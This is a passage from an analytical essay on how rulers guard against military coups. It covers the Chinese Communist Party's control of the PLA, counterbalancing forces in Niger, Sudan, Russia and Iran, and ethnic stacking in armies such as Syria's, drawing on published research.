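The Central Military Commission (CMC), a party body at the top of the system, appoints senior officers and controls troop movements. China's 1982 constitution also created a state commission of the same name, but the party fills both with the same people. The state commission gives the army a place in the constitution without giving the government or the legislature any say in how the army is used.

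Chinese leaders object to a "nationalised" army because if the party lost an election, or lost control of the legislature during a crisis, it would lose the army too. RAND (2025) argues that the PLA is built first to uphold the party's rule and only second to prepare for war. That may go too far, given how much China has spent on weapons suited to fighting the United States, but it explains why the party keeps arrangements that its officers might find inconvenient in battle.

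The Soviet collapse has made Chinese leaders more determined to keep the army under party control. Xi Jinping blames the collapse partly on the Soviet party's loss of the army to the state. In a speech to party officials in December 2012, soon after he took office, he said that nobody had been man enough to resist when the crisis came, and that the Chinese party must keep a firm grip on its army.

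The events of 1991 only partly support this lesson. Mikhail Gorbachev had ended the party's constitutional monopoly on power in 1990 and begun to loosen its hold on the army. But the party still had organisations inside the armed forces when the plotters moved in August 1991, and Gorbachev banned these organisations only after the coup failed. They were of little use while the party's leaders were on opposite sides, so one could conclude instead that a party army depends on unity at the top. Xi may well believe that too, but it is a lesson more about discipline among politicians than about the dangers of a national army.

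### Did the system prevent coups elsewhere?

The Soviet Union exported its model during the Cold War, so its clients can be compared with dictatorships that had Western patrons. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey, 2020) uses data on every autocratic client of a great power from 1946 to 2010. Support from the United States, Britain or France made no measurable difference to how long a regime lasted. Soviet support reduced the risk of collapse, which Casey attributes to the coup-prevention methods that Moscow imposed on its clients. He told Democracy Paradox that, in his data, the military never ousted a Soviet-backed regime.

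American advisers tried to build armies like their own, with independent, professional officers who stayed out of politics. This approach is close to Huntington's objective control, and it often failed in dictatorships that few officers regarded as legitimate. In South Vietnam, President Ngo Dinh Diem put political allies in command and built up a paramilitary force, and his American advisers thought he was ruining the army. In November 1960 American-trained paratroopers nearly overthrew him, but the paramilitaries held them off until loyal troops arrived. A coup with American support removed him in 1963. South Korean officers who seized power in 1961 regarded the coup as part of their professional duty.

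Casey's comparison is the best evidence that the Soviet system worked, but it cannot isolate the effect of commissars. Moscow did not choose its clients at random, and several of them, such as Cuba, Angola and Mozambique, came to power through revolutions and already had armies tied to a ruling party. In much of Eastern Europe, Soviet troops were close enough to crush a coup, whatever the local commissars did. Casey answers that regimes without a revolution of their own also proved durable when the Soviets imposed the system. Among these regimes, Ethiopia survived a coup attempt by its generals in 1989, and Afghanistan survived one by its defence minister in 1990.

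Rulers cannot easily copy the system on their own, because officers dislike having a junior party official countersign their orders. Casey names three ways to establish it: a revolutionary party can build a new army, as in China; a powerful patron can impose the system; or a ruler can attempt it and be lucky enough to survive the reaction. Muammar al-Qaddafi survived an attempt to remove him in 1975 and then tightened his control. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana tried similar measures, and his army overthrew him in 1966. Looking only at armies with working commissars therefore leaves out some of the rulers who were overthrown while trying to introduce them.

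### What Chinese promotions reveal

The party's hold on an army also depends on which officers it promotes. In *How the Party Commands the Gun*, Mattingly (2022) studied how far leaders chose generals for loyalty and how far for competence. He collected data on the careers of 1,231 senior PLA officers, covering more than 10,000 appointments, and focused on 674 who served between 1978 and 2019. Neither loyalty nor competence can be observed directly, so he used proxies. He counted an officer as tied to a leader if the officer had served in a military region or district while the future leader held a party or defence post there, and he used education and combat experience as proxies for competence.

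Xi's early career shows how such ties form. As governor of Fujian in 2000, he promised to protect the province's defence forces from a plan to halve the government's workforce. He would have met Wang Jiaocheng, then a deputy chief of staff in the wider military region, through a defence committee, and he later made Wang a regional commander.

About 41 per cent of officers with such a tie became full members of the party's Central Committee, compared with about 21 per cent of those without one. Education raised an officer's chances by about 13 percentage points and combat experience by about 31. Officers who had served as commissars were also more likely to become full members, by about 11 points after Mattingly adjusted for age and other differences. This counts against the view, which Lim attributes to some scholars, that commissars have always ranked below commanders in practice.

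Mattingly also argues that leaders care more about loyalty when they feel threatened at home. Around the party congresses of 1987 and 2012, which coincided with splits in the leadership, 39 per cent of the generals on the Central Committee had a tie to a top leader, compared with the usual 21 per cent. During the tension with the United States over Taiwan in the late 1990s, the share with combat experience rose from 6 to 23 per cent.

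The finding about threats at home is fragile because it rests on two congresses. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced Mattingly's main results from his data. But when they used the data to identify threatening periods, the results for domestic threats changed in size and sometimes in direction. The results for foreign threats held up somewhat better, and Mattingly has published a reply. The ties used to measure loyalty may also partly measure competence, because a leader may promote a former colleague he knows is good at the job.

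### Does control pass from the party to its leader?

Mao aimed his 1938 sentence at a rival, Zhang Guotao, as well as at generals as a group. Zhang, a party leader with a larger army than Mao's, had defied the leadership during the Long March, the communists' retreat across China in 1934 and 1935. In the same text Mao told communists to seek military power for the party and never for themselves, and gave Zhang as the example to avoid. The commissar system is poorly equipped to enforce the ban on seeking power for oneself. Commissars can detect an officer who builds a personal following, but they report upwards, and the system has no obvious way to act against the leader who receives their reports.

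In China that person is the chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC). Mattingly observes that the chairman has consistently been the country's most powerful leader, whether or not he also led the party or the state. Deng Xiaoping held no higher post when he sent the army into Beijing in 1989. Jiang Zemin remained chairman for nearly two years after Hu Jintao replaced him as party leader, and more of Jiang's military protégés were promoted under Hu than under Jiang himself.

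Xi Jinping has made the power of the Central Military Commission's chairman more explicit. Under the party's "chairman responsibility system", the chairman leads the commission's overall work and makes the final decision on all major military matters. The idea dates from the 1982 constitution, but under Hu Jintao the vice-chairmen ran much of the army's daily business. The party wrote the system into its charter in 2017. The commission is in effect the army's highest party committee, but because its chairman has the final say, collective decision-making does not bind it in the same way as it binds a regiment.

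Promotions seem to have changed as well. The Wilson Center's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, a later study by Mattingly of more than 12,000 appointments, found that under Hu, a career tie to a general on the CMC strongly predicted promotion. Officers also paid their patrons for advancement. Such ties became much less important under Xi, which could mean that promotion has become fairer or that the chairman has taken control of patronage from the generals, and both may well be true. Xi has also removed many generals since 2022, and Yang (2026), in *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, expects him to put loyalty before competence when he fills the CMC's empty seats.

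A party army does not always come under one man's control. In October 1964 the Soviet party leadership voted Khrushchev out, and neither the army nor the secret police tried to save him. Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, held the Chinese chairmanship from 1976, but Deng had much stronger support among the generals and had pushed him out by 1981. Xi is in a far stronger position than Hua was, after more than a decade of choosing the army's senior officers himself. If other party leaders voted to remove him, nearly all the generals deciding whether to accept the vote would owe their posts to him.

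## Do rival armed forces prevent coups?

A ruler without a disciplined party has little hope of filling an army with commissars, but most rulers can afford to raise a second armed force outside the regular army's command, so that each force can block the other. This strategy is called counterbalancing. The second force may be a presidential guard, a militarised police force, a militia or an armed intelligence service.

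In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin describes counterbalancing, the use of a second armed force to check the army, as one of the most common strategies against coups. Like the parallel forces in Quinlivan's cases, this second force answers to the ruler rather than to the army's commanders and is usually based near the capital. Rulers also tend to pay and arm it separately, so that a defence minister who joins a plot cannot disarm it or stop its wages.

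### How a second force can stop a coup

A coup depends on quick acceptance, so each officer outside the plot has to guess what everyone else will do. Suppose an officer expects to gain 1 by joining a coup that succeeds and to lose 3 by joining one that fails. He should join only if he thinks the chance of success is above three in four. A palace guard unit can keep him in barracks even if it couldn't beat the army, as long as it seems likely enough to fight that his estimate falls below that threshold.

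*#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, describes two reasons she gives why rival forces might stop a coup. First, commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so plotters cannot easily sound them out beforehand. Second, guards have a reason to fight if they foresee that the new rulers would probably disband their unit or cut it back. Plotters may promise to leave the unit alone, but after the coup they would have a well-armed force beside the palace that owed its existence to the old ruler.

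De Bruin's evidence in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) suggests that a second force works mainly by giving some soldiers an incentive to resist, and less by obstructing coordination. She based this partly on case studies of sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. One took place in Kenya under Daniel arap Moi in August 1982, when air force men took over the national radio station in Nairobi. Loyal army units and the General Service Unit, a paramilitary police force, defeated them within a day. The army did much of that fighting, so it is hard to tell how much the second force changed the result.

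### Fewer successes, but not fewer attempts

Many earlier studies looked only at rulers who had counterbalanced their armies and stayed in power, and Quinlivan's three cases have the same weakness. De Bruin (2021) says in *6+1 Questions* that she therefore included rulers who fell. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record who supervised each security force, how it was staffed and armed, and where it was based. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) describes the resulting dataset, which covers 375 forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010.

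Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, but De Bruin found that they were less likely to succeed against rulers who had a second force. She also checked whether the army's strength explained this result, but army strength was only weakly related to either counterbalancing or coup success. Presidential guards may help partly by making the leader harder to capture. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of what happened to leaders during coups between 1950 and 2017, found that coups were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and that capture was less likely where the regime had already created a presidential guard.

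Counterbalancing did not, however, make coup attempts rarer. In the year after a ruler created a new force, the risk of an attempt rose. De Bruin thinks officers resent a rival that takes money and standing from them. They may also want to act before the new force is ready to stop them.

The kind of force seems to matter. The risk of coup attempts was higher after the creation of new militias or intelligence services, while new presidential guards and militarised police showed no statistically significant effect. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built paramilitary police forces and stayed in power. Modibo Keïta of Mali relied on a popular militia, and his army overthrew him in 1968. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana created a presidential guard but was overthrown in 1966, so his case does not fit the statistics well. New forces of any one type are also rare, so the analysis could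 miss a real effect.

The new force may not have caused the rise in coup attempts. A ruler who hears rumours of a plot has good reason to form a guard quickly, and if the plotters then strike, the guard will seem to have provoked them. De Bruin acknowledges that her evidence cannot rule this out.

Her finding on attempts also conflicts with Jonathan Powell's earlier *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which McMahon and Slantchev cite. Powell used a worldwide sample from 1961 to 2000 and found counterbalancing effective. Researchers have measured counterbalancing in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement. Gutmann, an economist who reviewed De Bruin's book, therefore wanted her measure compared with the older ones. His own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

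### Generals, junior officers and ageing rulers

Some of the disagreement may come from treating all plotters alike. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) separated coups by elite officers from coups by lower-ranking combat officers in the Middle East and North Africa. Counterbalancing and a larger share of spending on defence did more to prevent coups by elite officers. Higher social spending reduced the risk from combat officers. Political liberalisation made coups by combat officers less likely but coups by elite officers more likely.

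A possible reason is that senior officers are few enough for a ruler to watch, pay and play off against one another. Captains and lieutenants are more numerous, live closer to the troops and often share the grievances of their home towns. A guard built to deter the chief of staff may do little to stop junior officers like Qaddafi, who was 27 when he took power in Libya.

Holger Albrecht argued in *The Myth of Coup-proofing* that even sophisticated coup-proofing delays coups without removing the danger. He used data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Coups became less frequent because coup-proofing ended the cascades in which one coup led to the next, as in Syria before 1970. But long-serving rulers were still at risk. Plotters tended to strike either just after power had changed hands or when a ruler had been in office so long that he had become a lame duck. They succeeded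 more often when the central military leadership supported them.

Tunisia fits the second pattern. Habib Bourguiba had led the country for thirty years when his prime minister, the former general Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had doctors declare him unfit to rule in November 1987. Albrecht concludes that the risk of a coup stayed constant, but he also finds that coups cluster at the beginning and end of a reign, and it is not obvious how the two fit together. He presumably means that a ruler's long survival doesn't show that the danger has passed. If so, twenty years without a coup are weak evidence that a ruler's measures against one work.

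### Niger's presidential guard

Niger's presidential guard stopped a coup in March 2021, days before President Mohamed Bazoum took office, according to ADF Magazine's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023). The same guard overthrew him on 26 July 2023.

Aksar, Lewis and Gauthier-Villars reconstructed the coup for Reuters from fifteen interviews. The guard, about 700 strong, was the best-equipped force in the capital, and Bazoum lived inside its compound. Its commander, General Abdourahamane Tiani, sounded out a few other commanders and waited until many troops had left for Independence Day celebrations a 20-hour drive away. His men then surrounded the president's house. Bazoum waited several hours in a safe room with secure communications, but nobody came to rescue him.

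The National Guard, a separate force, did take up positions around the compound that day. But the plotters already held President Bazoum, so anyone trying to restore him would have had to shoot first. The next day the army command sided with Tiani, saying that it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the forces, the same risk that should have protected Bazoum from a coup.

Accounts conflict over Tiani's motive. Reuters' sources said he feared dismissal because Bazoum had reduced the guard and begun to examine its budget. But New Left Review's *Rule by Junta* reports that Bazoum, in captivity, denied planning to remove him. It also argues that the state watched its soldiers so closely that only the force Bazoum trusted most could have carried out a coup.

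McCullough and Sandor (2024), in *Briefing*, think that patronage and guesswork among officers cannot explain why the rest of the army backed the coup so quickly. The guard's action, involving about 350 men, looked at first like a mutiny. Its leaders then presented the coup as a way to fix a failing war against jihadists and expel French troops, and soldiers assumed that everyone else would agree. This account is a useful addition to the guesswork explanation, though it partly explains why the officers guessed as they did.

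If the Reuters account is right, Bazoum faced a small version of the guardianship dilemma. Guards resist a coup because they expect to lose their position under new rulers. If the sitting president threatens that position, they have the same reason to turn against him. The day after the coup, Liberia's military chief, Prince Johnson, urged leaders in the region to limit the power of their guards. But Bazoum seems to have been doing this, and a guard is probably most dangerous when its commander expects to lose his troops but still has them.

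Tiani now rules Niger and depends on the guard himself. The guard gets the best equipment and the safest postings while regular units take losses at the front, according to allAfrica's analysis *Mali* (2026), which describes Niger as having two armies. In late August 2026, young soldiers, many of them from the front, attacked the main air base in the capital. They outnumbered the guard sent against them, and ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) reports that they held out until Russian troops intervened on the ground and from the air. Algeria also sent four fighter jets in support, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Real Coup in Niger Was Algeria’s* (2026).

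The mutiny looks much like the danger that counterbalancing was least able to prevent in Albrecht and Eibl's study. It probably had more to do with jihadist attacks than with envy of the guard, though each grievance would have made the other worse. The guard could not have put the mutiny down so quickly without foreign help.

Favoured units other than guards also turn on governments. Special forces led a successful coup in Guinea in 2021 and a failed one in Benin in December 2025. In *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap*, Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes (2026) blame governments and foreign partners, including the United States, for building up elite units while neglecting the institutions meant to control them. Such units gain prestige and cohesion, and come to see themselves as the state's real protectors.

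### War between the forces in Sudan

Omar al-Bashir took power in a coup and ruled Sudan for thirty years with several armed forces around him. In 2013 his government formed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) out of militias that had fought for it in Darfur. The RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, came from outside the army's officer class, and Bashir later put the force under his own direct authority. The RSF also had its own income from gold and from hiring out fighters for the war in Yemen.

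The arrangement failed its first serious test in April 2019, when protesters filled Khartoum and the army and the RSF removed Bashir together. De Bruin's argument implies that the RSF would resist, since new rulers might disband it. But Hemedti was strong enough to bargain for a place in the new regime, and he became deputy head of the ruling council. In October 2021, he and the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, overthrew the civilians they had been sharing power with.

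The question of disbanding the RSF came up again in December 2022, when an agreement to restore civilian rule required the RSF to merge into the army. The army's generals wanted the merger completed in about two years and Hemedti wanted ten. They also disagreed about who would command him in the meantime. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and each side accused the other of starting it.

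De Bruin had warned of this in her book. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but she found that they escalate more often where an armed counterweight exists. She compared two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war. Sudan's war did not begin with an ordinary coup attempt, so it does not directly test her finding. Still, each force was strong enough to block the other and to keep fighting for years.

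The war has driven about 14 million people from their homes. Global Rift's *Sudan's Army Is Winning Back Kordofan. Peace Is No Closer* (2026) reports that the army broke the RSF's siege of al-Obeid, a city south-west of Khartoum, and by mid-November was within about 60 kilometres of an important RSF base. Hendawi's *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (2026) describes the army advancing slowly in the west while the RSF makes small gains in the south-east.

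A plan to absorb a separate force also set off Russia's Wagner mutiny. Wagner was a nominally private army, paid largely by the state and run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered irregular units fighting in Ukraine to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused, and on 24 June his men took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. He called off the mutiny that evening after the president of Belarus brokered a deal. Two months later he died in a plane crash.

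The Kremlin had used Wagner mainly to fight in Ukraine and other countries, so it was not a typical counterweight. Russia had one in the National Guard, which Vladimir Putin created in 2016 and placed directly under himself. Neither the National Guard nor the army did much to stop Wagner's column before it turned back. Within days, the National Guard's commander said his force would get tanks and heavy weapons. These might help it stop another mutiny, but they would also make the National Guard a more serious threat if it rebelled.

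### Iran's Revolutionary Guards

Iran's clerics did not trust the army they inherited from the shah, whom they had overthrown in 1979. They removed thousands of officers and set up the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps as their own armed force. When Iraq invaded in 1980, the regime found that it still needed the old army, the Artesh. The war also turned the Guards from a militia into a second military, with its own ground, air and naval forces.

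Under Iran's constitution, the army and the Revolutionary Guards owe loyalty to different things. *Constrained Shield* (Little 2026), a paper by a US Army colonel, contrasts two articles, under which the army guards the country's independence and territory while the Guards protect the revolution and its achievements. Both forces answer to the Supreme Leader, who appoints their senior commanders. Inside the army, an Ideological-Political Organization teaches religion and watches for disloyalty, much as commissars do.

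The army remains larger, with roughly 420,000 personnel, but the Guards control the weapons and units that matter most to the regime. These include the ballistic missiles, the Quds Force (which works with armed groups abroad) and the Basij militia (which helps suppress protest at home). In 2007 the Guards' navy took the lead in the Persian Gulf, where a clash with American ships was most likely. The army depends on the ordinary defence budget and has old equipment, while the Guards have income from construction companies and other sources that sanctions affect less.

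The Guards used this position in politics long before the recent wars. During the student protests of July 1999, two dozen of their commanders wrote to the elected president, Mohammad Khatami, warning that their patience was running out. They could put pressure on him without removing him. A study that counts coups would score Iran as a success for counterbalancing, because no coup has toppled the regime since 1979, but it would not measure the growing power of the force that was supposed to protect the regime.

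Ali Khamenei, Supreme Leader from 1989, balanced the Guards against the regime's other factions. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed him and dozens of senior military and government figures. In Little's view, his death gave security and military bodies more say in decisions and strengthened the Guards' influence, while the army gained no independence. The wars of 2025 and 2026 also damaged the army's air defences, ships and airfields more than the Guards' missiles and drones. Little works for US Central Command and relies on published sources, so his account is more reliable on the damage to weapons than on who now makes decisions in Tehran.

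Analysts who think the Guards are weakening have considerable evidence. Israel killed their commander, Hossein Salami, in June 2025, which suggested that Israeli intelligence had penetrated the force deeply. In 2024 Israel had killed most of the leadership of Hezbollah, an allied Lebanese movement that the Guards had helped to build, and another ally, the Asad regime in Syria, had collapsed that December. In 2026 the Guards' navy lost ships, and their missile sites were among the main targets. Many of their soldiers are conscripts, and commanders with businesses may care more about protecting them than about the revolution.

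Both views can be right, because a force can lose much of its fighting power and still gain influence over a government whose other institutions have lost more. It is harder to predict what would happen if the Guards' commanders turned on each other, now that the man who settled their disputes is dead. The army could in principle decide the outcome. But the regime spent four decades making sure the army could not act politically, and analysts think its conscripts are the soldiers most likely to defect in a crisis.

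## Does recruiting from the ruler's own group secure loyalty?

Many rulers who raise a guard or a second army fill it with their own people. Ethnic stacking means filling key military posts or units with members of the ruler's own ethnic, sectarian or family group. The University of St Andrews' *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power* calls shared ethnicity a shortcut for loyalty. An officer's origins are usually easier to find out than his opinions.

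### Trust and shared fate

Stacking can work through trust. Members of a group often have relatives and acquaintances in common, so a ruler can ask people who know a candidate about him and put pressure on his family if he misbehaves. But Hafez al-Asad's brother confronted him in Damascus in 1984 despite this kind of trust.

Recruiting from the ruler's own group can also secure loyalty because its members may share his fate. If outsiders blame the whole group for what he has done, his fall endangers even those who dislike him. They may think him corrupt and have gained nothing from his rule, yet still fight for him because they fear his enemies more, and that fear can last long after they stop liking him.

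A battalion commander from the ruler's group has more reason to fight for the regime the less he expects its successors to spare him. Suppose he values life under the present regime at 1, a safe life under its successors at 0.6, and death or ruin at 0. If his battalion fights, the regime survives with probability *p*, and defeat ruins him. If his battalion gives up, the regime falls and the victors spare him with probability *s*. Fighting is worth *p* to him and giving up is worth 0.6 × *s*. If he thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of being spared, he will fight whenever the regime's chance of survival is above 6 per cent. If he thinks he has an 80 per cent chance, he will fight only if the regime's chance of survival is above 48 per cent.

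A ruler can lose an officer from his own group if the officer comes to think that he can survive without the ruler, or that fighting can no longer save either of them.

### Building and dismantling ethnic armies

Early cross-country studies found little consistent link between ethnicity and coups, and later statistical work on coup-proofing mostly left ethnicity out. Harkness (2016), in *The ethnic army and the state*, argued that the link appears at particular moments, and concentrated on decolonisation and democratisation. She combined case studies with original data on the history and ethnic politics of African armies. Leaders who tried to build an ethnic army or dismantle one they had inherited provoked coup attempts and other violent resistance from officers.

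When a ruler fills the army with his own group, officers who expect to lose their careers, or worse, have good reason to act before he finishes. In Uganda under President Milton Obote, a Langi, senior officials decided to use Acholi and Langi soldiers, who made up about three-quarters of the army, to disarm and purge everyone else. In January 1971 Idi Amin, the army's commander and a member of the small Kakua group, overthrew Obote. Amin then massacred Acholi and Langi soldiers and filled the army with Kakua, Nubians and former rebels from southern Sudan. He faced at least seven coup attempts before Tanzania's army drove him out.

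A new government may be no safer if it leaves a predecessor's ethnic army alone. *The Ethnic Politics of Coup Avoidance* (2011), which compares Zambia and Uganda, argues that countries are most likely to avoid coups when government and army lean towards the same group, or when both are ethnically balanced. An election can upset the first arrangement by changing the government but not the officers. The elected leader must then either accept the mismatch or try to change the army and risk the resistance that Harkness describes.

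Her findings also make long-lived ethnic armies look less reassuring, because the rulers who command them got through the dangerous period of building them, and others who tried did not.

### Trading coups for civil wars

Filling the army with the ruler's own group pushes others out, and they may then rebel from outside it. In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) asked why African rulers exclude ethnic groups when this can start a civil war. He argues that leaders who share control of the army cannot trust one another, because each has armed followers he could use to seize full power. Each therefore has a reason to strike first. As the threat grows, the ruler expels his rivals and tends to exclude their ethnic group as well.

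To test this, Roessler combined a dataset on which ethnic groups hold power with his own records of the ethnicity of people behind coups and rebellions. Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them to power than to exclude other groups in the government. In the three years after such a purge, these former allies and members of their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the regime. Exclusion replaced some of the risk of a coup with a risk of civil war.

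The multiple is large partly because people at the top of a regime seldom need to start a rebellion. Rulers may also purge the groups already most likely to turn on them, in which case the purge did not cause all of the later violence.

In Chad, Idriss Déby, an officer from the Zaghawa people, helped Hissène Habré take power in 1982 and commanded his army. In 1989 Habré accused Déby and other Zaghawa of plotting against him. Déby escaped to Sudan, raised a rebel force and took the capital in December 1990.

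The trade can still make sense for a ruler. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, cites data on more than 500 leaders who lost office by irregular means. Coups removed over five times as many of them as rebellions did. Rebellions usually begin far from the capital, which gives the ruler time to respond. Roessler's later work suggests that rulers share power when their rivals are strong enough to threaten the capital from outside. A review of his book, *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, reports that power-sharing is more common where the government and its challengers are both strong, and that rebellion is less likely there but coups are more likely.

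Soldiers from a distrusted group who stay in the army may not fight. In Iraq, an American general complained as early as 2008 that the government of Nuri al-Maliki, a Shia, was replacing Sunni commanders with men who did not know the areas they were sent to. When Islamic State attacked in the summer of 2014, as many as 30,000 soldiers fled from about 800 militants, according to reports that Powell cites. Many units were also short of men, equipment and training, so sectarian appointments were only part of the problem.

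In *Divided Armies* (2020), a study of wars since 1800, Jason Lyall scores armies by how many of their soldiers come from ethnic groups that the state has discriminated against or attacked. He argues that armies with more such soldiers suffer more desertion and defection, and that their commanders spend effort guarding against their own men. On this view, unequal treatment causes these problems, and an army drawn from many groups can fight well if the state treats them as equals.

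### Which soldiers leave?

Theodore McLauchlin's *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010) compares ethnic preference with individual rewards and punishments. A soldier who serves for pay and promotion must keep judging whether the regime will last long enough to deliver them. A rebellion makes everyone reconsider at once, and if enough soldiers expect the regime to fall, they leave and bring it down. Under ethnic preference, the regime treats soldiers as loyal or disloyal according to their group, which gives them strong reasons to behave that way. If the excluded group rebels, its soldiers may then defect while those from the favoured group stay.

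McLauchlin illustrated this with the Muslim Brotherhood's uprising in Syria from 1977 to 1982, Jordan's civil war of 1970 and the Iranian revolution. Three cases are too few to test the theory, but the Iraqi uprisings of 1991 broadly fit it. Many Kurdish units and some Shia ones defected, while most Sunni units stayed loyal to Saddam Hussein.

Bahrain's army had no defections during the protests of 2011. Political scientists often explain this by pointing out that its soldiers and the royal family are Sunni, while most Bahrainis are Shia. Holger Albrecht disagrees in an account published by the American University in Cairo, giving more weight to the army's complex organisation and to close monitoring. He also notes that it employed many foreign mercenaries. When an army recruited from the ruler's own group stays loyal, it is often hard to separate the effect of that recruitment from the effect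 of the surveillance that goes with it.

### How Syria's army held together after 2011

Alawites, the minority to which the Asad family belongs, made up roughly four-fifths of Syria's officer corps when protests began in 2011, according to the Doha Institute's *Why Most Syrian Officers Remain Loyal to Assad*. *For Money or Liberty?* (Ohl, Albrecht and Koehler, 2015) gives a similar share only for some elite units, such as the Republican Guard and the Fourth Armoured Division. Ordinary soldiers were mostly conscripts, and their religious make-up resembled that of the country, which has a Sunni majority.

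The Syrian army shrank from 295,000 active personnel in spring 2011 to 120,000 in spring 2014 through casualties and desertion. By July 2014, up to 100,000 soldiers had deserted. But the chain of command survived. About 70 high-ranking officers announced their defection between June 2011 and March 2013, but many of them had worked in logistics and infrastructure, so the fighting units lost little. In Yemen, by contrast, whole units changed sides, according to the Belfer Center.

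Ohl and colleagues interviewed about 90 people who had left the Syrian military, nearly all of them Sunni Arabs. Most did not describe the war as a sectarian struggle. Eighty-nine per cent disagreed that members of a unit should share religious beliefs, and roughly half had left the country instead of joining the rebels. One man told fifteen fellow Sunni soldiers that he planned to desert, and only one went with him.

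The regime's sectarian propaganda made soldiers wary of one another. Ohl and colleagues think this helps explain why they deserted one by one instead of mutinying. The regime also paid for information about likely deserters. According to The New Arab, it kept Sunni conscripts largely confined to their bases and left most of the fighting to militias linked to Iran. Senior officers had more to lose by deserting, and one mentioned having a good salary, several cars and a farm.

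This evidence supports McLauchlin's prediction about the excluded group. It explains less about why Alawites stayed, because the interviews covered only people who had left. Fear was probably a large part of the reason. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army* reports that talk of an existential threat, partly exaggerated and partly real, helped mobilise militias in Alawite and Shia communities early in the war.

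### Why it dissolved in 2024

On 27 November 2024 the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham and its allies attacked from Idlib in north-west Syria. They took Aleppo in two days and Damascus on 8 December, and Bashar al-Asad fled. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army* puts the attackers at 20,000 to 30,000 and the government's troops at 60,000 or more. Loyal units did not defend the capital, and *Anatomy of a Military Fall* (Sayigh, 2024) adds that they seemed unwilling to fight even for the Alawite stronghold on the coast.

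Many soldiers were too poor to see much point in fighting. Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* (2024) describes a conscript who earned the equivalent of $40 a month and sometimes spent all of it on extra food. Days before the regime fell, Asad ordered a 50 per cent raise for career soldiers, but AFP's *Syria's Assad* describes their salaries as almost worthless by then. Poverty makes the regime less worth saving. If the commander in the earlier example values life under it at 0.7 instead of 1, and still expects an 80 per cent chance of being spared, he will fight only if the regime's chance of survival is above 69 per cent. But pay had lagged behind prices for most of the war, so low pay cannot explain why the army collapsed when it did.

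The army was also exhausted and short of men. The conscript's outpost had three soldiers instead of nine because others had bribed their way out. The defence ministry had discharged nearly 25,000 reservists between 2023 and May 2024. Nearly 800 senior officers had died in combat by the end of 2013, and from 2018 Russian advisers had told commanders to lead from the rear. When the attack came, many junior officers near Aleppo had to decide for themselves whether to hold or run.

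Foreign allies had compensated for these weaknesses. Iranian advisers and Hezbollah officers ran much of the army's command, according to Reuters' sources. Most of them had left by the time Aleppo fell, and Russia, busy in Ukraine, carried out few air strikes. The army had fought without most of its Russian air support once before, for eight days in early 2020, when Turkish strikes and rebel attacks killed more than 400 soldiers. Its lines largely held, according to Syria Revisited. But at that time soldiers could still expect the Russians to come back, and many of the Iranian and Hezbollah commanders were still in the country. Sayigh thinks the loss of foreign support may have been the tipping point for the senior command.

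Belhadj Klaz argues in *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime* (2024) that competing intelligence services had dominated and weakened the army for decades, and that corruption and desertion resulted from this. This plausibly explains why the army was so weak, but the same services had controlled it in 2012, when it did not collapse.

The Alawites supposedly had most to fear, yet they did not make a last stand, partly because many had already stopped believing that Asad protected them. The Media Line's *Why Did the Assad Regime Collapse So Quickly?* puts the community's losses between 2011 and 2016 at around 100,000, while Sayigh speaks of tens of thousands over the whole war. In his view, Asad broke an implicit pact with the Alawites by letting those who had fought for him sink into poverty. By the time Asad fell, more than 30,000 young Alawite men on the coast were evading conscription. In the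 last days the regime called for volunteers again, which a researcher quoted in Enab Baladi's *11 days end 53 years* saw as an attempt to mobilise Alawites through fear.

The rebels' behaviour may have weakened that fear. They generally treated surrendering soldiers humanely, which The New Arab considers a key reason so many gave up. An Alawite soldier told New Lines Magazine that a rebel woke him at his base on 8 December, took him to Homs by motorcycle, gave him food and money and told him to go home to his family. Asad had already fled by that morning, so this story cannot explain the earlier collapse. Nobody surveyed Alawite officers about what they expected from the rebels.

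The allies' departure best explains the timing, because it left the army without much of its command and made defeat look certain. Poverty and heavy losses explain why so few Alawites tried to keep fighting anyway. The belief that the rebels would show mercy probably mattered too, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

Sayigh thinks senior commanders may well have told Asad to step down at the end. But even then they did not stage a coup, because the Syrian army, unlike Egypt's in 2011, had no habit of acting independently of the ruler and no standing apart from the community it drew on.

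The danger Alawites shared was real, but by December 2024 Asad could no longer protect them from it. In March 2025, after Asad loyalists attacked the new government's forces on the coast, some 1,400 people, most of them civilians, died in massacres that mainly targeted Alawites, according to a United Nations commission of inquiry.

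## What do purges achieve?

Even a ruler who recruits from his own group usually distrusts some of his commanders. He can purge them, which means dismissing, arresting or executing them because he doubts their loyalty or because they belong to a rival network.

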